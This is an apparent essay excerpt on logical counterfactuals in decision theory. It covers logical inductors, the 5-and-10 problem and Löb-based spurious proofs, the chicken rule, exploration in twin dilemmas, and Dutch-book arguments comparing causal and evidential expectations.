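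The proof shows that anyone who could exploit the conditional prices could also exploit the original ones. Suppose "the twin cooperates and M" costs 45 cents and M costs 90 cents, so the conditional price of the twin's cooperation is 50 cents. A trader who thinks this is too low can buy one share of the first sentence and sell half a share of M, at no net cost. If M is false, the holdings are worth nothing. If M is true, the trader gains 50 cents when the twin cooperates and loses 50 cents when it defects, the same as from buying a share in the twin's cooperation for 50 cents. A trader who could make unlimited gains at the conditional prices could therefore also make unlimited gains at the original prices, which the criterion rules out.

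The argument requires the price of M to stay above some positive level on all but finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this holds if M is consistent with Γ. The conditional prices then have all the properties already described, now with respect to a theory in which the programs match. They converge, become coherent in the limit, and reflect further patterns in what the two programs do.

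The effect of conditioning on M depends on what M covers. If Γ can represent computable functions, it proves what any halting program outputs, so for one round between two halting programs, M is either provable or refutable. If M is provable, its price converges to 1, and conditioning on it helps only until the price is close to 1. M can be consistent with Γ but not provable if it covers infinitely many rounds ("the programs match in every round") or concerns physical machines that may fail. Its price then converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, and conditioning on it has a lasting effect.

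If the market still prices the twins' acts as independent, conditioning on M counts a belief twice, just as fixing an agreement node did. If M is provable, this distortion fades as prices come to reflect the link, but the agent may have to choose before then.

The guarantee does not constrain prices if Γ refutes M, as it does when the programs differ in the round in question. Once the deductive process has published enough to contradict M, no assignment of true and false makes both M and the theorems true. A trader's holdings then have no further plausible values, so those values cannot grow without limit, and any sequence of prices meets the criterion. The trade in the earlier example is worth nothing when M is false, so nobody can make unlimited gains by correcting the conditional prices. If the price of M reaches exactly 0, the definition gives probability 1 to the twin cooperating and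 also to the twin defecting.

The same gap affects a and b. In any single round, the agent's program either cooperates or defects, so one of the two sentences she conditions on is refutable, and the theorem guarantees nothing about that one. The results for long series of rounds are more helpful, provided that each act still has a substantial probability on the day she has to choose. Garrabrant and colleagues list sensible answers to questions about contradictory situations among the things a good reasoner should provide, but they say it is unclear how well their own algorithm does this.

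### Links as shared proofs

The proposal in *Operationalizing FDT* to compare arguments, which an agent can use even if she already knows both outputs, adapts a measure called algorithmic mutual information. Let K(X) be the length of the shortest program that prints the string X, and K(X, Y) the length of the shortest program that prints both X and Y. The algorithmic mutual information of the two strings is

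I(X : Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y).

The algorithmic mutual information between two strings is large when a description of one makes the other much shorter to describe. To apply the idea to facts, the essay replaces the shortest program with the shortest proof. If a proof of the agent's output takes 1,000 lines, a proof of her twin's output also takes 1,000, and a proof of both takes 1,100, then the mutual information between the outputs is 900 lines. People often become confident of a mathematical claim without a proof, so the essay also proposes extending the measure to heuristic arguments.

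The commenters object that this measure detects only positive dependence. A comparison with probabilities makes the objection clearer. In an efficient code, an event of probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to describe. Suppose that two drivers in the game of Chicken each dare with probability 1/2, but both dare with probability only 1/8. Each event alone takes 1 bit and the combination takes 3, so the corresponding measure is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. It is negative because one driver's daring makes the other's less likely. With proof lengths, the measure cannot fall much below zero, because placing one proof after the other proves both facts with only a few extra symbols to join them.

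This is a serious defect for an agent choosing in Chicken, where the right act depends on the direction of the link. If one driver's program computes the other's answer and reverses it, a proof that the first swerves contains most of a proof that the second dares, and the overlap is about as large as for two drivers who always match. From the outputs, the agent could tell that the drivers differed this time, but not what the other driver would have done if she had chosen differently. A false sentence has no proof in a consistent theory, so the measure cannot compare the act she takes with the one she doesn't. Heuristic arguments might avoid this problem, since there can be a reasonable argument for a false conclusion. Even then, the agent would need some way to turn 900 shared lines into a probability.

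### Comparing how programs run

Another approach is to compare the programs step by step. *Logical Correlation*, by niplav, notes that there is no established way to estimate the strength of such a link. A twin of the agent with a slightly longer fingernail is strictly a different program, but the difference should hardly matter. Another program might return the same answer as the agent for entirely different reasons, so that a small change in the input would make their answers differ. The essay therefore aims to measure how similarly two programs reach their outputs.

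Its first formula applies to Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Let o₁ and o₂ be the outputs, and let d measure the distance between two strings, for example by the number of bits that differ. The score is

d(o₁, o₂) + 1 − e^(−T),

where a lower score means a stronger link. To find T, one compares the two tapes one step before the end, then two steps before the end, and so on back to the start of the shorter run. The distance found k steps before the end is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor, and T is the total. With γ below 1, later steps count for more.

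Suppose two programs return the same output, and their tapes differ only by 2 bits one step before the end and by 1 bit two steps before the end. With γ = 0.5, T is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25, and the score is about 0.71. Programs with the same output always score below 1, however differently they work, while programs with different outputs score at least 1 if d counts differing bits.

This ranking can be the reverse of what an agent needs. *Logical Correlation* considers a program that finishes by flipping every bit of its result. If it otherwise runs the agent's own computation, her decision determines its output, yet the program scores worse than an unrelated one that happens to return her answer. The essay accepts this for now. A commenter asks why the measure should be a distance at all, since ordinary correlations can be negative as well as positive. As with proof lengths, a useful measure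 has to distinguish a program that reliably does the opposite of what the agent does from one that has nothing to do with her.

The formula also rates a program and its mirror image as very different, even though the mirror image does the same work in the opposite direction along the tape. A second formula, meant to correct this, estimates how much each cell of the tape contributes to an output bit. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit among players by averaging what each adds to every possible group of the others. It then rearranges the cells of one tape to fit the other as closely as possible. But unrestricted rearrangement can make dissimilar programs look alike, and a penalty for complicated rearrangements counts against the mirror image again. The second formula also does not detect the similarity between two programs that do the same pieces of work in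 a different order.

Another commenter suggests asking how hard it would be to compute the second program's output given the first's, but notes that this makes a poor distance measure because the answer can depend on the direction. That may be an advantage for decisions, since a single symmetric score can't represent a link that is stronger in one direction than the other. Suppose that both twins cooperate with probability 0.3, only the second cooperates with probability 0.2, and both defect with probability 0.5. If the first cooperates, the second is certain to, but if the second cooperates, the probability that the first does is only 0.6.

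An agent could use these scores to estimate a probability, though none of them is itself a probability. She could collect pairs of programs with a score near 0.7, run them, and record how often the second cooperates when the first does and when it doesn't. In a logical inductor, a trader could use the score to decide its bets. If the score repeatedly predicted matches that the prices didn't reflect, the trader would profit until the prices adjusted. Measures of similarity can therefore inform the market's estimates without replacing them.

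### When two parties disagree about a link

Two parties with different experience can estimate the strength of the same link very differently. Suppose two allies are considering a small sacrifice, in the hope that a distant third party who reasons as they do will do something they want. The first ally thinks the third party will act with probability 0.9 if the allies make the sacrifice and 0.3 if they don't. The second puts these probabilities at 0.5 and 0.45. If the sacrifice loses the allies 1 unit of value and the third party's act gains them 5, the first ally expects a net gain of 2 units from making the sacrifice and the second expects a net loss of 0.75.

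The allies cannot settle the dispute by observing the third party's choice, because they will either make the sacrifice or not, and so can test at most one number in each pair. Averaging their numbers would leave out how each ally arrived at an estimate, so one proposal is to compare their methods instead. Before they decide, neither ally knows which case will occur, so each applies the same rules of thumb to both. They learned those rules on other problems and can also test them on other problems.

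For example, the allies could find 1,000 pairs of simpler programs in which the first program cooperates. Suppose the second program also cooperates in 620 of these pairs. If the first ally's method gives the second program a 0.9 probability of cooperating in each pair, and the second ally's method gives 0.5, the average squared error is 0.314 for the first method and 0.25 for the second. This favours the second ally's method, but it does not show that the method will work for the distant third party.

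If both allies use logical inductors, they can combine the bets of the traders that have done best in each market. This takes fairly little computation, but a trader may have done well only because the others in its market were poor. A more thorough solution is to run one market with all the traders from both, starting from an average of the two initial weightings and using everything that either ally has observed. This takes much more computation. The first method has less of a disadvantage when the allies have specialised in separate areas of mathematics, because their traders would have had little to correct in each other's bets.

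The procedure works for two allies who ask the same question about a third party. Twins who disagree about their own link are asking different questions, because each wants to know how likely the other is to cooperate given what she herself does. They can still share methods, but their estimates can differ even when both are correct.

Further thought also carries a risk, because if the allies work out what the third party will do, their sacrifice no longer gives them any evidence about it. The proposal avoids this by assuming that the third party is far too complex for them to predict. The rules of thumb have a similar problem. An agent may be able to learn the best rule for comparing two acts only from calculations that also show her that she never takes one of them. Some logical inductor would have the rule without that knowledge, but to pick out that inductor, she would already have to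 know which rule she was looking for.

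## Supposing an action that the agent will not take

An agent needs a logical counterfactual to value an act that she knows she will not take. A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would hold if a computation had an output that it does not have. The division by zero described earlier arises even without a twin or a predictor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates it with the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent who cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. If she knows her own program well enough to predict which bill she will take, taking the other has probability zero.

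People cope with this easily. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find it hard to imagine taking the $5, and may conclude that she would have to be blind to do it, but she still sees that she would end up with less. Demski and Garrabrant worry about an agent who takes the $5, knows that she will, and cannot discover her mistake because her predictions about taking the $10 are absurd.

### A trader who never has to pay

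Garrabrant shows how this can happen to an agent who uses a logical inductor, a market whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the agent's output on day n is Aₙ, which is 5 or 10, and her utility Uₙ is Aₙ/10. She takes 5 if

Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = 5] > Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = 10],

where Eₙ is the expected value at that day's prices, and otherwise she takes 10. One would hope that she learns to take 10, but Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor for which she settles on 5.

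In this market, one trader starts with most of the wealth and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that are cancelled if their condition turns out false. A contract conditional on 10, for instance, pays Uₙ dollars if the agent takes 10, and otherwise the buyer gets her money back. Each day goes as follows:

1. The rich trader keeps the price of the contract conditional on 5 at about 50 cents, which is its correct value.
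2. It pushes the price of the contract conditional on 10 down to almost nothing, although the correct value is $1.
3. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes 5.
4. The contracts conditional on 5 pay what they cost, and the contracts conditional on 10 are cancelled. The rich trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day.

A better-informed trader might buy the second contract for a cent, expecting to receive a dollar. But it only gets its cent back, so it never becomes rich enough to correct the price. The construction assumes that each day's result is known by the next day. If results take longer, the rich trader can use the same trick on days further apart.

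The agent's belief about taking 10 is a spurious conditional. The convergence theorems for logical inductors do not rule it out, because the prices of "the agent takes 10 and gets nothing" and "the agent takes 10" both fall to zero, and their ratio can stay close to 1.

A commenter on the post suggested funding traders who bet that each act has at least some minimum probability, so that the rich trader would lose its money. The reply was that the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes 10 sometimes, regardless of whether the market expects her to.

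Another exchange in the comments concerns a limit of the example. The agent's utility follows from her act by a one-line proof, so an inductor that obeyed the rules of propositional logic and gave probability 1 to everything already proved would solve this particular problem. The example stands in for harder problems, in which the agent cannot find such a proof in time and has to generalise from experience.

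### Proofs that make themselves true

Proof is not a complete remedy, however, because agents that rely on it have spurious conditionals too. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". It takes 5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and 10 otherwise. If the search is long enough, the program always takes 5, even though it gets exactly the amount it takes.

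This follows from Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a proof of P would imply that P is true, then it can prove P. Let P be "if the program takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The program finds the proof and takes 5.
2. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The program does not take 10, so the second half is vacuously true.
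4. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The formal system can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.
5. The program finds that proof and takes 5.

A longer search does not correct the mistake, because the spurious proof is valid and searching longer makes the program more likely to find it. Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example "slightly cheated" by treating 10 as the default. A program that searches for any proofs about the two payoffs, shortest first, would take 10, because the proofs of the true payoffs are very short. But if we rewrite the world's program in an equivalent form that is harder to predict, those proofs become long while the spurious one hardly grows, and the program may find the spurious one first.

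Self-fulfilling proofs can also be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses the program DupocBot(k), which cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent will cooperate. When it plays against a copy of itself, a short enough proof of cooperation would make its own conclusion true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that such a proof exists whenever k is large enough, so both copies cooperate. A repair that removed every self-fulfilling proof would also remove this cooperation, so the repair has to be more selective.

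### The chicken rule

Vladimir Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* contains a more selective repair, which he credits jointly to Vladimir Nesov. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which chooses a rule from observations to acts in advance.) His agent can consult an imaginary device, a halting oracle, that tells it whether a given sentence has any proof at all in a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic. It then proceeds in three steps:

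1. If S proves that the agent does not take some act, take that act immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a payoff that S proves the agent gets if it takes that act.
3. Take the act with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the chicken rule. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the world's program implies that one box pays $1,000,000 and both boxes pay $1,000, so S proves both conditionals. If S also proved that one box pays $42, it could combine the two claims about one box to prove that the agent does not take one box. By step 1, the agent would then take one box, and S would have proved something false. So if S proves only truths, it cannot prove the $42 conditional, and the agent takes one box. By the same argument, the agent cooperates with an identical program that has the same payoffs. In the comments, Slepnev considered the case of different programs moderately difficult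 and the case of different payoffs very difficult.

The agent is still deterministic, but S can no longer prove which acts it avoids. This requires an oracle that no computer could have. An earlier version searched only for proofs up to a fixed length, which Slepnev disliked because nothing in the problem determines that length. Commenters asked whether one could instead recognise a spurious conditional by its shortest proof, which would rely on the condition being false. Slepnev answered that someone could defeat this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

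*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* raises a further problem for tests of this kind. In its example, act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while any other act pays 5. Peano arithmetic is generally thought to be consistent, so intuitively act 1 would pay 10. But suppose the agent would take act 1 only because of the chicken rule, that is, only if Peano arithmetic had proved that it would not. If the agent did take act 1, Peano arithmetic could also prove that it does, by following the computation to its end, and so would be inconsistent. Peano arithmetic can carry out this argument itself, and therefore proves "if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0".

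It does not prove the opposite conditional, so comparing proof lengths favours the wrong conditional. The chicken rule guarantees that S assigns each act a consistent set of consequences, but the agent can take an unwanted act only if S has gone wrong, and here the payoff depends on whether S has gone wrong. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* concludes from Troll Bridge, a related problem, that even agents who condition on their acts can behave foolishly.

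### Exploration in the 5-and-10 problem

Exploration is the corresponding repair for agents who use probabilities. The agent takes every act with at least a small probability ε, so that its results can be observed. In Garrabrant's version:

- if the price of "the agent takes 5" is below ε, she takes 5;
- if the price of "the agent takes 10" is below ε, she takes 10;
- otherwise, she compares the two conditional expectations as before.

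If the market's probability that the agent will take 10 falls too low, she takes it. The rich trader's contracts are then no longer cancelled, and it has to pay about $1 on each contract it sold for almost nothing. As this repeats, the trader loses its wealth, the price of the contract rises, and the agent eventually takes 10 in all but a fraction ε of rounds. If ε is 0.05, she takes 5 in one round in twenty, and her average utility is 0.975, close to the maximum of 1.

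Exploration has to be unpredictable to the agent herself. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if she could tell in advance that she was not about to explore, she could treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about the others. They also explain why ordinary uncertainty about her hardware cannot replace exploration. Suppose that an agent always goes left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged her circuits. The probability of going right is positive, so the conditional expectation is well defined. But going right would be evidence that she had gone insane, so she would go left because she associates going right with the bad consequences of insanity, which is the wrong reason.

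Exploration is risky because one bad act may be disastrous, and an agent who makes many decisions will sooner or later try it. Exploration also requires a long series of similar choices, since an agent who chooses only once has no later chance to use what she learns.

### How exploration breaks the link

Exploration causes a more serious problem for linked choices. An agent who explores can take the same act either because it has the highest expected utility or because her exploration rule requires it. Someone who predicts her well may foresee the act in the first case but not in the second.

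Garrabrant considers a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power who tries to imitate the agent. Suppose the payoffs are those of the twin dilemma, both players begin by cooperating, and the agent defects in 5 per cent of rounds to explore. The opponent cannot tell which rounds these are and cooperates in all of them. The agent gets 3 when she cooperates and 5 when she defects, so she learns to defect. The opponent notices and begins to defect too. The agent now gets 1 when she defects and 0 when she cooperates to explore, which confirms that defecting is better. Both end up with 1 per round instead of 3. At every stage her data show that the opponent's action does not depend on hers, although over the whole series the opponent has followed her policy.

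Like the coin-toss experiment on twins, her exploration measures what happens when something other than her usual computation produces the act. An agent who meant to follow evidential decision theory therefore learns the probabilities that a causal decision theorist would use.

The link would survive if the twins explored in the same rounds. Two copies with the same pseudorandom generator and seed would defect together, get 1, and learn to cooperate. A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed a similar small random element to help with proofs. Slepnev objected that the copies would need correlated random variables, which he thought unrealistic in the prisoner's dilemma.

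In Garrabrant's second example, the predictor is the market itself. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's utility is

Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5).

She is paid for what she takes, and is paid much more for being expected to take 5. The price Pₙ does not depend on whether she explores in a given round. With ε at 0.05, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Takes 5 this round | Takes 10 this round |
|---|---|---|
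| Usually takes 5 (price 0.95) | 100 | 105 |
| Usually takes 10 (price 0.05) | 10 | 15 |

Taking 10 yields 5 more than taking 5 in both rows, and exploration lets the agent compare payoffs only within a row. The agent therefore learns to take 10 and averages 14.75, whereas an agent that usually took 5 would average 100.25.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learning algorithms that choose acts by their estimated values, so the difficulty is not limited to logical inductors. In problems like Newcomb's, such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one that chooses only acts that are optimal given that the agent follows it. A policy of usually taking 5 is not ratifiable in Garrabrant's example, because taking 10 pays more once the market predicts 5.

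Demski and Garrabrant's example of a job applicant shows that the distinction can matter. An interviewer who can read an applicant's source code wants a security guard who would not steal. Stealing once as an unpredictable experiment may be profitable, because the interviewer cannot foresee it and may not bother to punish an anomaly, but an applicant who is disposed to steal will not get the job.

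In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski considers the direct remedy of exploring in a way that others can foresee. But if the agent's own inductor can foresee the exploration too, the probability of the act she won't take is again near zero. And in the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who sees that she is about to cooperate may defect, so she learns to defect anyway.

For the second problem, Demski suggests exploring policies instead of acts. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the opponent's probability of cooperating. An opponent who can see that the agent is using NicerBot has a reason to cooperate, and the agent can learn that it benefits from the policy. But a sophisticated opponent might defect until the agent adopted an even more generous policy. For the first problem, the agent could let a less advanced stage of the inductor choose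 the policy, since opponents who have thought for longer can foresee what that stage does. It is unclear how early this stage can be and still choose sensibly.

A commenter on Demski's post describes exploration and the chicken rule as ways of cutting every logical link that the agent can cut, so that whatever remains correlated with her act counts as its effect. This also cuts links that help her, such as an opponent's ability to predict that she will cooperate. In other games an agent would want to cut such links. For example, a traveller avoiding Death does better if Death cannot predict his random choice.

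### Training traders on every possible act

The remaining proposals are attempts to supply better conditionals directly. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes a scheme in which the agent gives each trader a possible act as an input, and the trader outputs the bets it would make if she took that act. The market then produces a complete set of prices for each act, and she takes the act with the highest expected utility under that act's prices. Because she does not condition on her act, she never divides by a small probability.

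Afterwards, the scheme updates each trader's budget according to its bets for the act the agent took. A trader with a good general rule can therefore earn money on one act and influence the prices for another, much as the allies' rules of thumb in the previous section were useful outside the problems where they learned them.

In the 5-and-10 problem, however, a trader might predict correctly for 5 but wrongly predict a utility of zero for 10. If the agent keeps taking 5, this trader earns exactly as much as one that is right about both. The market has no evidence for preferring the accurate trader, and if the other starts out richer, the agent never discovers the error. Benson-Tilsen expects that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it as a baseline.

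### Early exploration and added noise

Nisan Stiennon's *logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* tries to keep the advantages of exploration while letting predictors see it coming. The starting point is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has slightly less time to think than the agent:

Uₙ = 1,000,000 × Pₙ₋₁(one box) + 1,000 if the agent takes both boxes.

Under ordinary exploration, the predictor does not foresee the rounds in which the agent explores by taking both boxes, so those rounds pay about $1,001,000 and she learns to take both. Nisan's agent decides whether to explore at a much earlier stage, k, when both acts still have a substantial probability. The predictor has reasoned past stage k, so it knows whether she is about to explore. When she later needs the value of an act she is almost certain not to take, she uses the inductor's stage-k expectation,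 conditional on her exploring that act. That expectation is about $1,000 for taking both boxes, so she takes one box.

The weakness is that stage k knows less than the agent does now. Suppose we add a term that pays another $1,000,000 for taking both boxes if a sentence X is true. The predictor gives X a probability of 1/2, but the agent knows whether it is true. She ought to take both boxes exactly when X is true, and if the predictor expects this, it gives one box a probability of 1/2. When X is false, taking one box is worth $500,000. The value from stage k for taking both boxes is

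$1,000 + 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $501,000,

because stage k does not know that X is false. She would take both boxes, contrary to the assumption.

Nisan therefore combines the early stage's ignorance of the act with the later stage's knowledge of X:

Eₙ[U | A = a] = Σₓ Eₖ[U | A = a, explore, X = x] × Pₙ(X = x | explore).

When X is false, the value of taking both boxes now drops to $1,000, and the agent takes only one. When X is true, taking both is worth $1,501,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so she takes both, as she should.

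This works if X carries no information about the exploratory act. Otherwise, using what the agent knows about X could reveal which act she takes, and the alternative would be impossible again. In that case, Nisan replaces X with Y, a noisy version of X that is as informative about X as possible without revealing anything about the act. The idea comes from differential privacy, which adds noise to data so that people can use the data without learning about any one individual.

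The post states a theorem that, for a suitable inductor, such an agent does at least as well as any agent that always takes the same act. The proof chooses the inductor by adding a rich trader that always bets on the best constant act. The same device trapped Garrabrant's agent, but here the trader helps the agent. The theorem therefore does not show that an arbitrary inductor would learn the right act. The agent also has to be given the right stage k and the right Y.

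Nisan later added a warning that the post has major flaws. Y is constructed to maximise the information it carries about X once the act is known, but the theorem and examples work only if Y maximises that information without the act being known. The choice of X also matters more than the post assumed, and including plenty of facts in it is not enough. The $501,000 example is still useful for showing the problem, which is that an agent has to forget what she will do without forgetting everything else she learned along with it.

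### Cutting proofs out of a graph

Another approach copies the way an intervention cuts arrows. *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, a forum post by Bunthut, draws a graph whose nodes are sentences. An edge joins two sentences if a single rule of inference turns one into the other. The post uses rules that replace a sentence with an equivalent one, so the edges have no direction. A proof is a path from a trivially true sentence to the sentence proved.

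Changing one sentence in this graph achieves nothing. If we declare it false, we can still prove it by another route, for instance through its double negation, and then we have a contradiction. Bunthut therefore supposes a whole set of sentences at once:

1. Choose the sentence e whose truth under the supposition is in question.
2. Choose a set C that every proof of e has to pass through, with no unnecessary members.
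3. Decide for each member of C whether to keep it or replace it with its negation.
4. Remove the inferences that lead into C or the negations of its members from sentences provable without C, and treat the chosen versions as given.
5. If e now follows and no contradiction does, e would be true under the supposition.

The method fails at the second and third steps, because Bunthut gives no rule for turning the agent's single supposition, that her program cooperates, into a set C and a choice of negations. For the twin dilemma, e might be "the twin defects". If the twins' programs are identical, the sentence "this program defects" could block every proof of e, and negating it changes both acts. If the programs are only similar, e also has a proof that traces the steps of the twin's program and never mentions the agent's. C must then contain a step of that proof, and the modeller has to decide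 whether to negate it. That decision settles whether the twin's act follows the agent's, which the method was supposed to determine.

Bunthut suggests the picture may still explain why logical inductors that have run only briefly often give sensible answers about false suppositions. If the supposition is closer in the graph to its consequences than the axioms are, the inductor may find the path from the supposition first. The sensible answers would then disappear as the inductor ran longer and found the proof from the axioms.

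### What an agreement node repairs

Garrabrant's postCDT avoids some of these failures because it sets the agent's act instead of conditioning on it. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent can set her act to 10 and read the payoff from the causal graph, so she does not need the agreement node.

The payoff is only as reliable as the table the agent reads it from. If the modeller has written that taking 10 pays 10, no spurious conditional can arise. If the agent has to fill in the table from a market with no record of her taking 10, the rich trader can supply a false entry, and neither the intervention nor the node will correct it. The commenter who proposed implementing *postCDT* with a logical inductor also raised this worry, and asked whether exploration, combined with rescaling the probabilities separately for each act, would remove it.

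With a twin, the small probability recurs as q, the agent's prior for the twin's cooperation. Once she has worked out that her program defects, she also knows that an exact copy defects, so q falls towards zero. If the node is unreliable, she stops cooperating once q is low enough, and if it is perfectly reliable, the calculation is again 0/0 when q reaches zero. To avoid this, she would have to take q from an earlier state in which she had not yet foreseen either act, and then she faces Nisan's problem of what else to forget.

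The agreement node can preserve the link during exploration only if the agent does not estimate the link from exploratory rounds. In Garrabrant's prisoner's dilemma, the opponent cooperates whenever the agent defects to explore, so an agent who fitted her graph to those rounds would conclude that no agreement node belongs in it. If she includes one because she has compared the two programs, she keeps it despite the data. This is reasonable for copies whose usual acts come from the same computation, but it also means that she could not use the data to correct a mistake about the programs.

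Even with a perfect set of probabilities, she could not determine whether to hold the agreement fixed. *Counterfactuals, thick and thin* gives the example of someone who guesses heads when a fair coin lands tails. Had they guessed tails, the coin would still have landed tails. But if we instead hold fixed that the guess was wrong, the coin would have landed heads. The probabilities allow both answers, because the coin and the mismatch are each independent of the guess. Pearl's causal graphs add information about causes, which favours the first answer, but according to the post nobody had yet formalised an equivalent for logical uncertainty. An agreement node gives the second kind of answer, which is plausible for a twin who runs the same program, although it is absurd for a coin.

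## Whether such conditioning is coherent

An agent can have two expectations for each act a. Conditioning on the act gives the conditional expectation edt(a) = E[U | A = a], and supposing it gives the counterfactual expectation cdt(a) = E[U | do(A = a)]. Here "do" now covers any kind of supposition, including one that sets a logical node or holds an agreement node fixed. How much may edt(a) and cdt(a) differ for a reasonable agent?

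A weak rule is hard to dispute. If X would happen were the agent to do a, and she does a, then X happens. Demski states it as an axiom in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, with C(X | a) for "X would hold if she did a":

C(X | a) and a → X

An agent who is certain of her act must then expect the same payoff from it on either calculation. The rule does not constrain her beliefs about the acts she does not take, which cause the trouble. Demski argues for a stronger rule, that the two expectations should be equal for every act with positive probability.

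### Bets against the gap

The argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, as do well-known arguments for the axioms of probability. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone gives two incompatible events probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, but gives a probability of only 0.6 that one or the other will happen. She will buy a $1 ticket on each event for 70 cents in total and sell a $1 ticket on "one or the other" for 60 cents. The payouts cancel, so she loses 10 cents whatever happens. The argument assumes that her beliefs determine which bets she regards as fair.

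To apply Demski's version to the twin dilemma, suppose the twin matches the agent with probability 0.95 whichever act she chooses. When she considers an act counterfactually, however, she leaves the twin's chance of cooperating at 0.5. She is undecided and gives each of her own acts probability 0.5. If each unit of payoff is worth $1, cooperating has a conditional expectation of $2.85 and a counterfactual expectation of $1.50. Defecting has a conditional expectation of $1.20 and a counterfactual expectation of $3.00.

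1. Before the choice, a bookmaker offers the agent a contract for 20 cents. If she cooperates, it pays her $1.50 when the twin cooperates and costs her $1.50 when the twin defects. If she defects, it is void.
2. She values the contract at 0.5 × (0.95 × $1.50 − 0.05 × $1.50), or 67.5 cents, and buys it.
3. As she makes her choice, the bookmaker offers her 10 cents to take the contract back. Supposing that she cooperates, she gives the twin an even chance of cooperating, so the contract is worth nothing. Supposing that she defects, it is void.
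4. She sells it whichever act she chooses, and has lost 10 cents.

Leaving out the 20 cents she has already paid, her counterfactual expectations at step 3 are as follows.

| | Keeps the contract | Sells it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| Defects | 3.00 | 3.10 |

The bookmaker does not need to know what the agent will do. For any act a where edt(a) and cdt(a) differ, the contract pays U − cdt(a) if edt(a) is the higher of the two and cdt(a) − U if it is the lower. Its price must be less than P(a) × |edt(a) − cdt(a)|. An agent whose counterfactual chance of a match was also 0.95 would value the contract at $1.35 when supposing that she cooperates, and she would cooperate and keep it.

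### What the bets assume

The argument requires the act to have positive probability just before the choice. If the agent gave cooperating a probability of only 0.01, she would pay at most 1.35 cents for the contract, and the bookmaker's profit would shrink. Demski accepts in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that a gap is easier to defend as the act becomes less likely. At probability zero the argument no longer applies, so a causal theorist who knows that she will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can avoid it. She agrees with the evidential theorist about the value of taking both boxes and disagrees only about the value of taking one, which she won't do.

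Demski replies that realistic agents are seldom certain of their acts, and that a decision theory should also give good advice to agents who don't always follow it. Suppose the agent intends to defect and cooperates only when her exploration rule makes her. She sells the contract in the rounds where she defects, but it is void in those rounds, and she may still hold it in the rounds where she cooperates and it counts. She therefore escapes a sure loss. Demski's complaint is then against causal decision theory rather than the agent, because the theory would still advise her to sell in the rounds where she cooperates.

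The argument also requires that buying the contract not change the agent's later act or the twin's. Demski suggests making the stakes tiny, for instance by multiplying every payment by 0.001, so that they matter less than the original payoffs. This works unless the two acts were exactly tied. His earlier argument for the same equality needed a different assumption, "implementability", about what an agent achieves by randomising between acts. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), he called this the hardest of his assumptions to accept.

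Foresight is a more serious difficulty. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, note that someone who expects to pay a fee to reverse a purchase may not buy in the first place. Likewise, if the agent here knows that both offers are coming, she can work out that buying the contract will cost her 10 cents, and she declines.

An earlier version of Demski's argument avoids this because the bookmaker makes the second offer whether or not the agent accepts the first. As she defects, she can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if the twin cooperates, which is worth 50 cents on her counterfactual estimate. Once she has defected, she puts the twin's chance of cooperating at 0.05, so she will sell the bookmaker an identical ticket for 10 cents. She would make that sale whether or not she had bought the first ticket, so foreseeing it gives her no reason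 to refuse the first offer. The tickets cancel and she has lost 30 cents.

This version works only if she is still undecided when she buys. As she becomes sure that she will defect, her overall probability that the twin cooperates falls from 0.5 towards 0.05. On the usual causal calculation, the ticket is then worth 5 cents and defecting is worth 1.20, the same as its conditional expectation. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* uses this feature of causal decision theory, called decision dependence, to defend the theory against a dilemma about determinism. Bets that accompany an act can also change which act is best. Schwarz works through a case with a button, a prediction and a side bet, in which an agent who decides not to press expects to gain 50 cents overall and has no reason to change her mind.

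### Paying to avoid one's own choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer's own example allows for foresight. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right with probability 0.75. Any box he buys therefore has a 0.25 probability of containing $3, so he loses 25 cents on average if he buys one.

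A causal decision theorist buys one anyway. At least one box contains money whatever the seller predicted, so his probabilities that each box contains money sum to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/2. Since his purchase cannot change the contents, he values that box at $1.50 or more.

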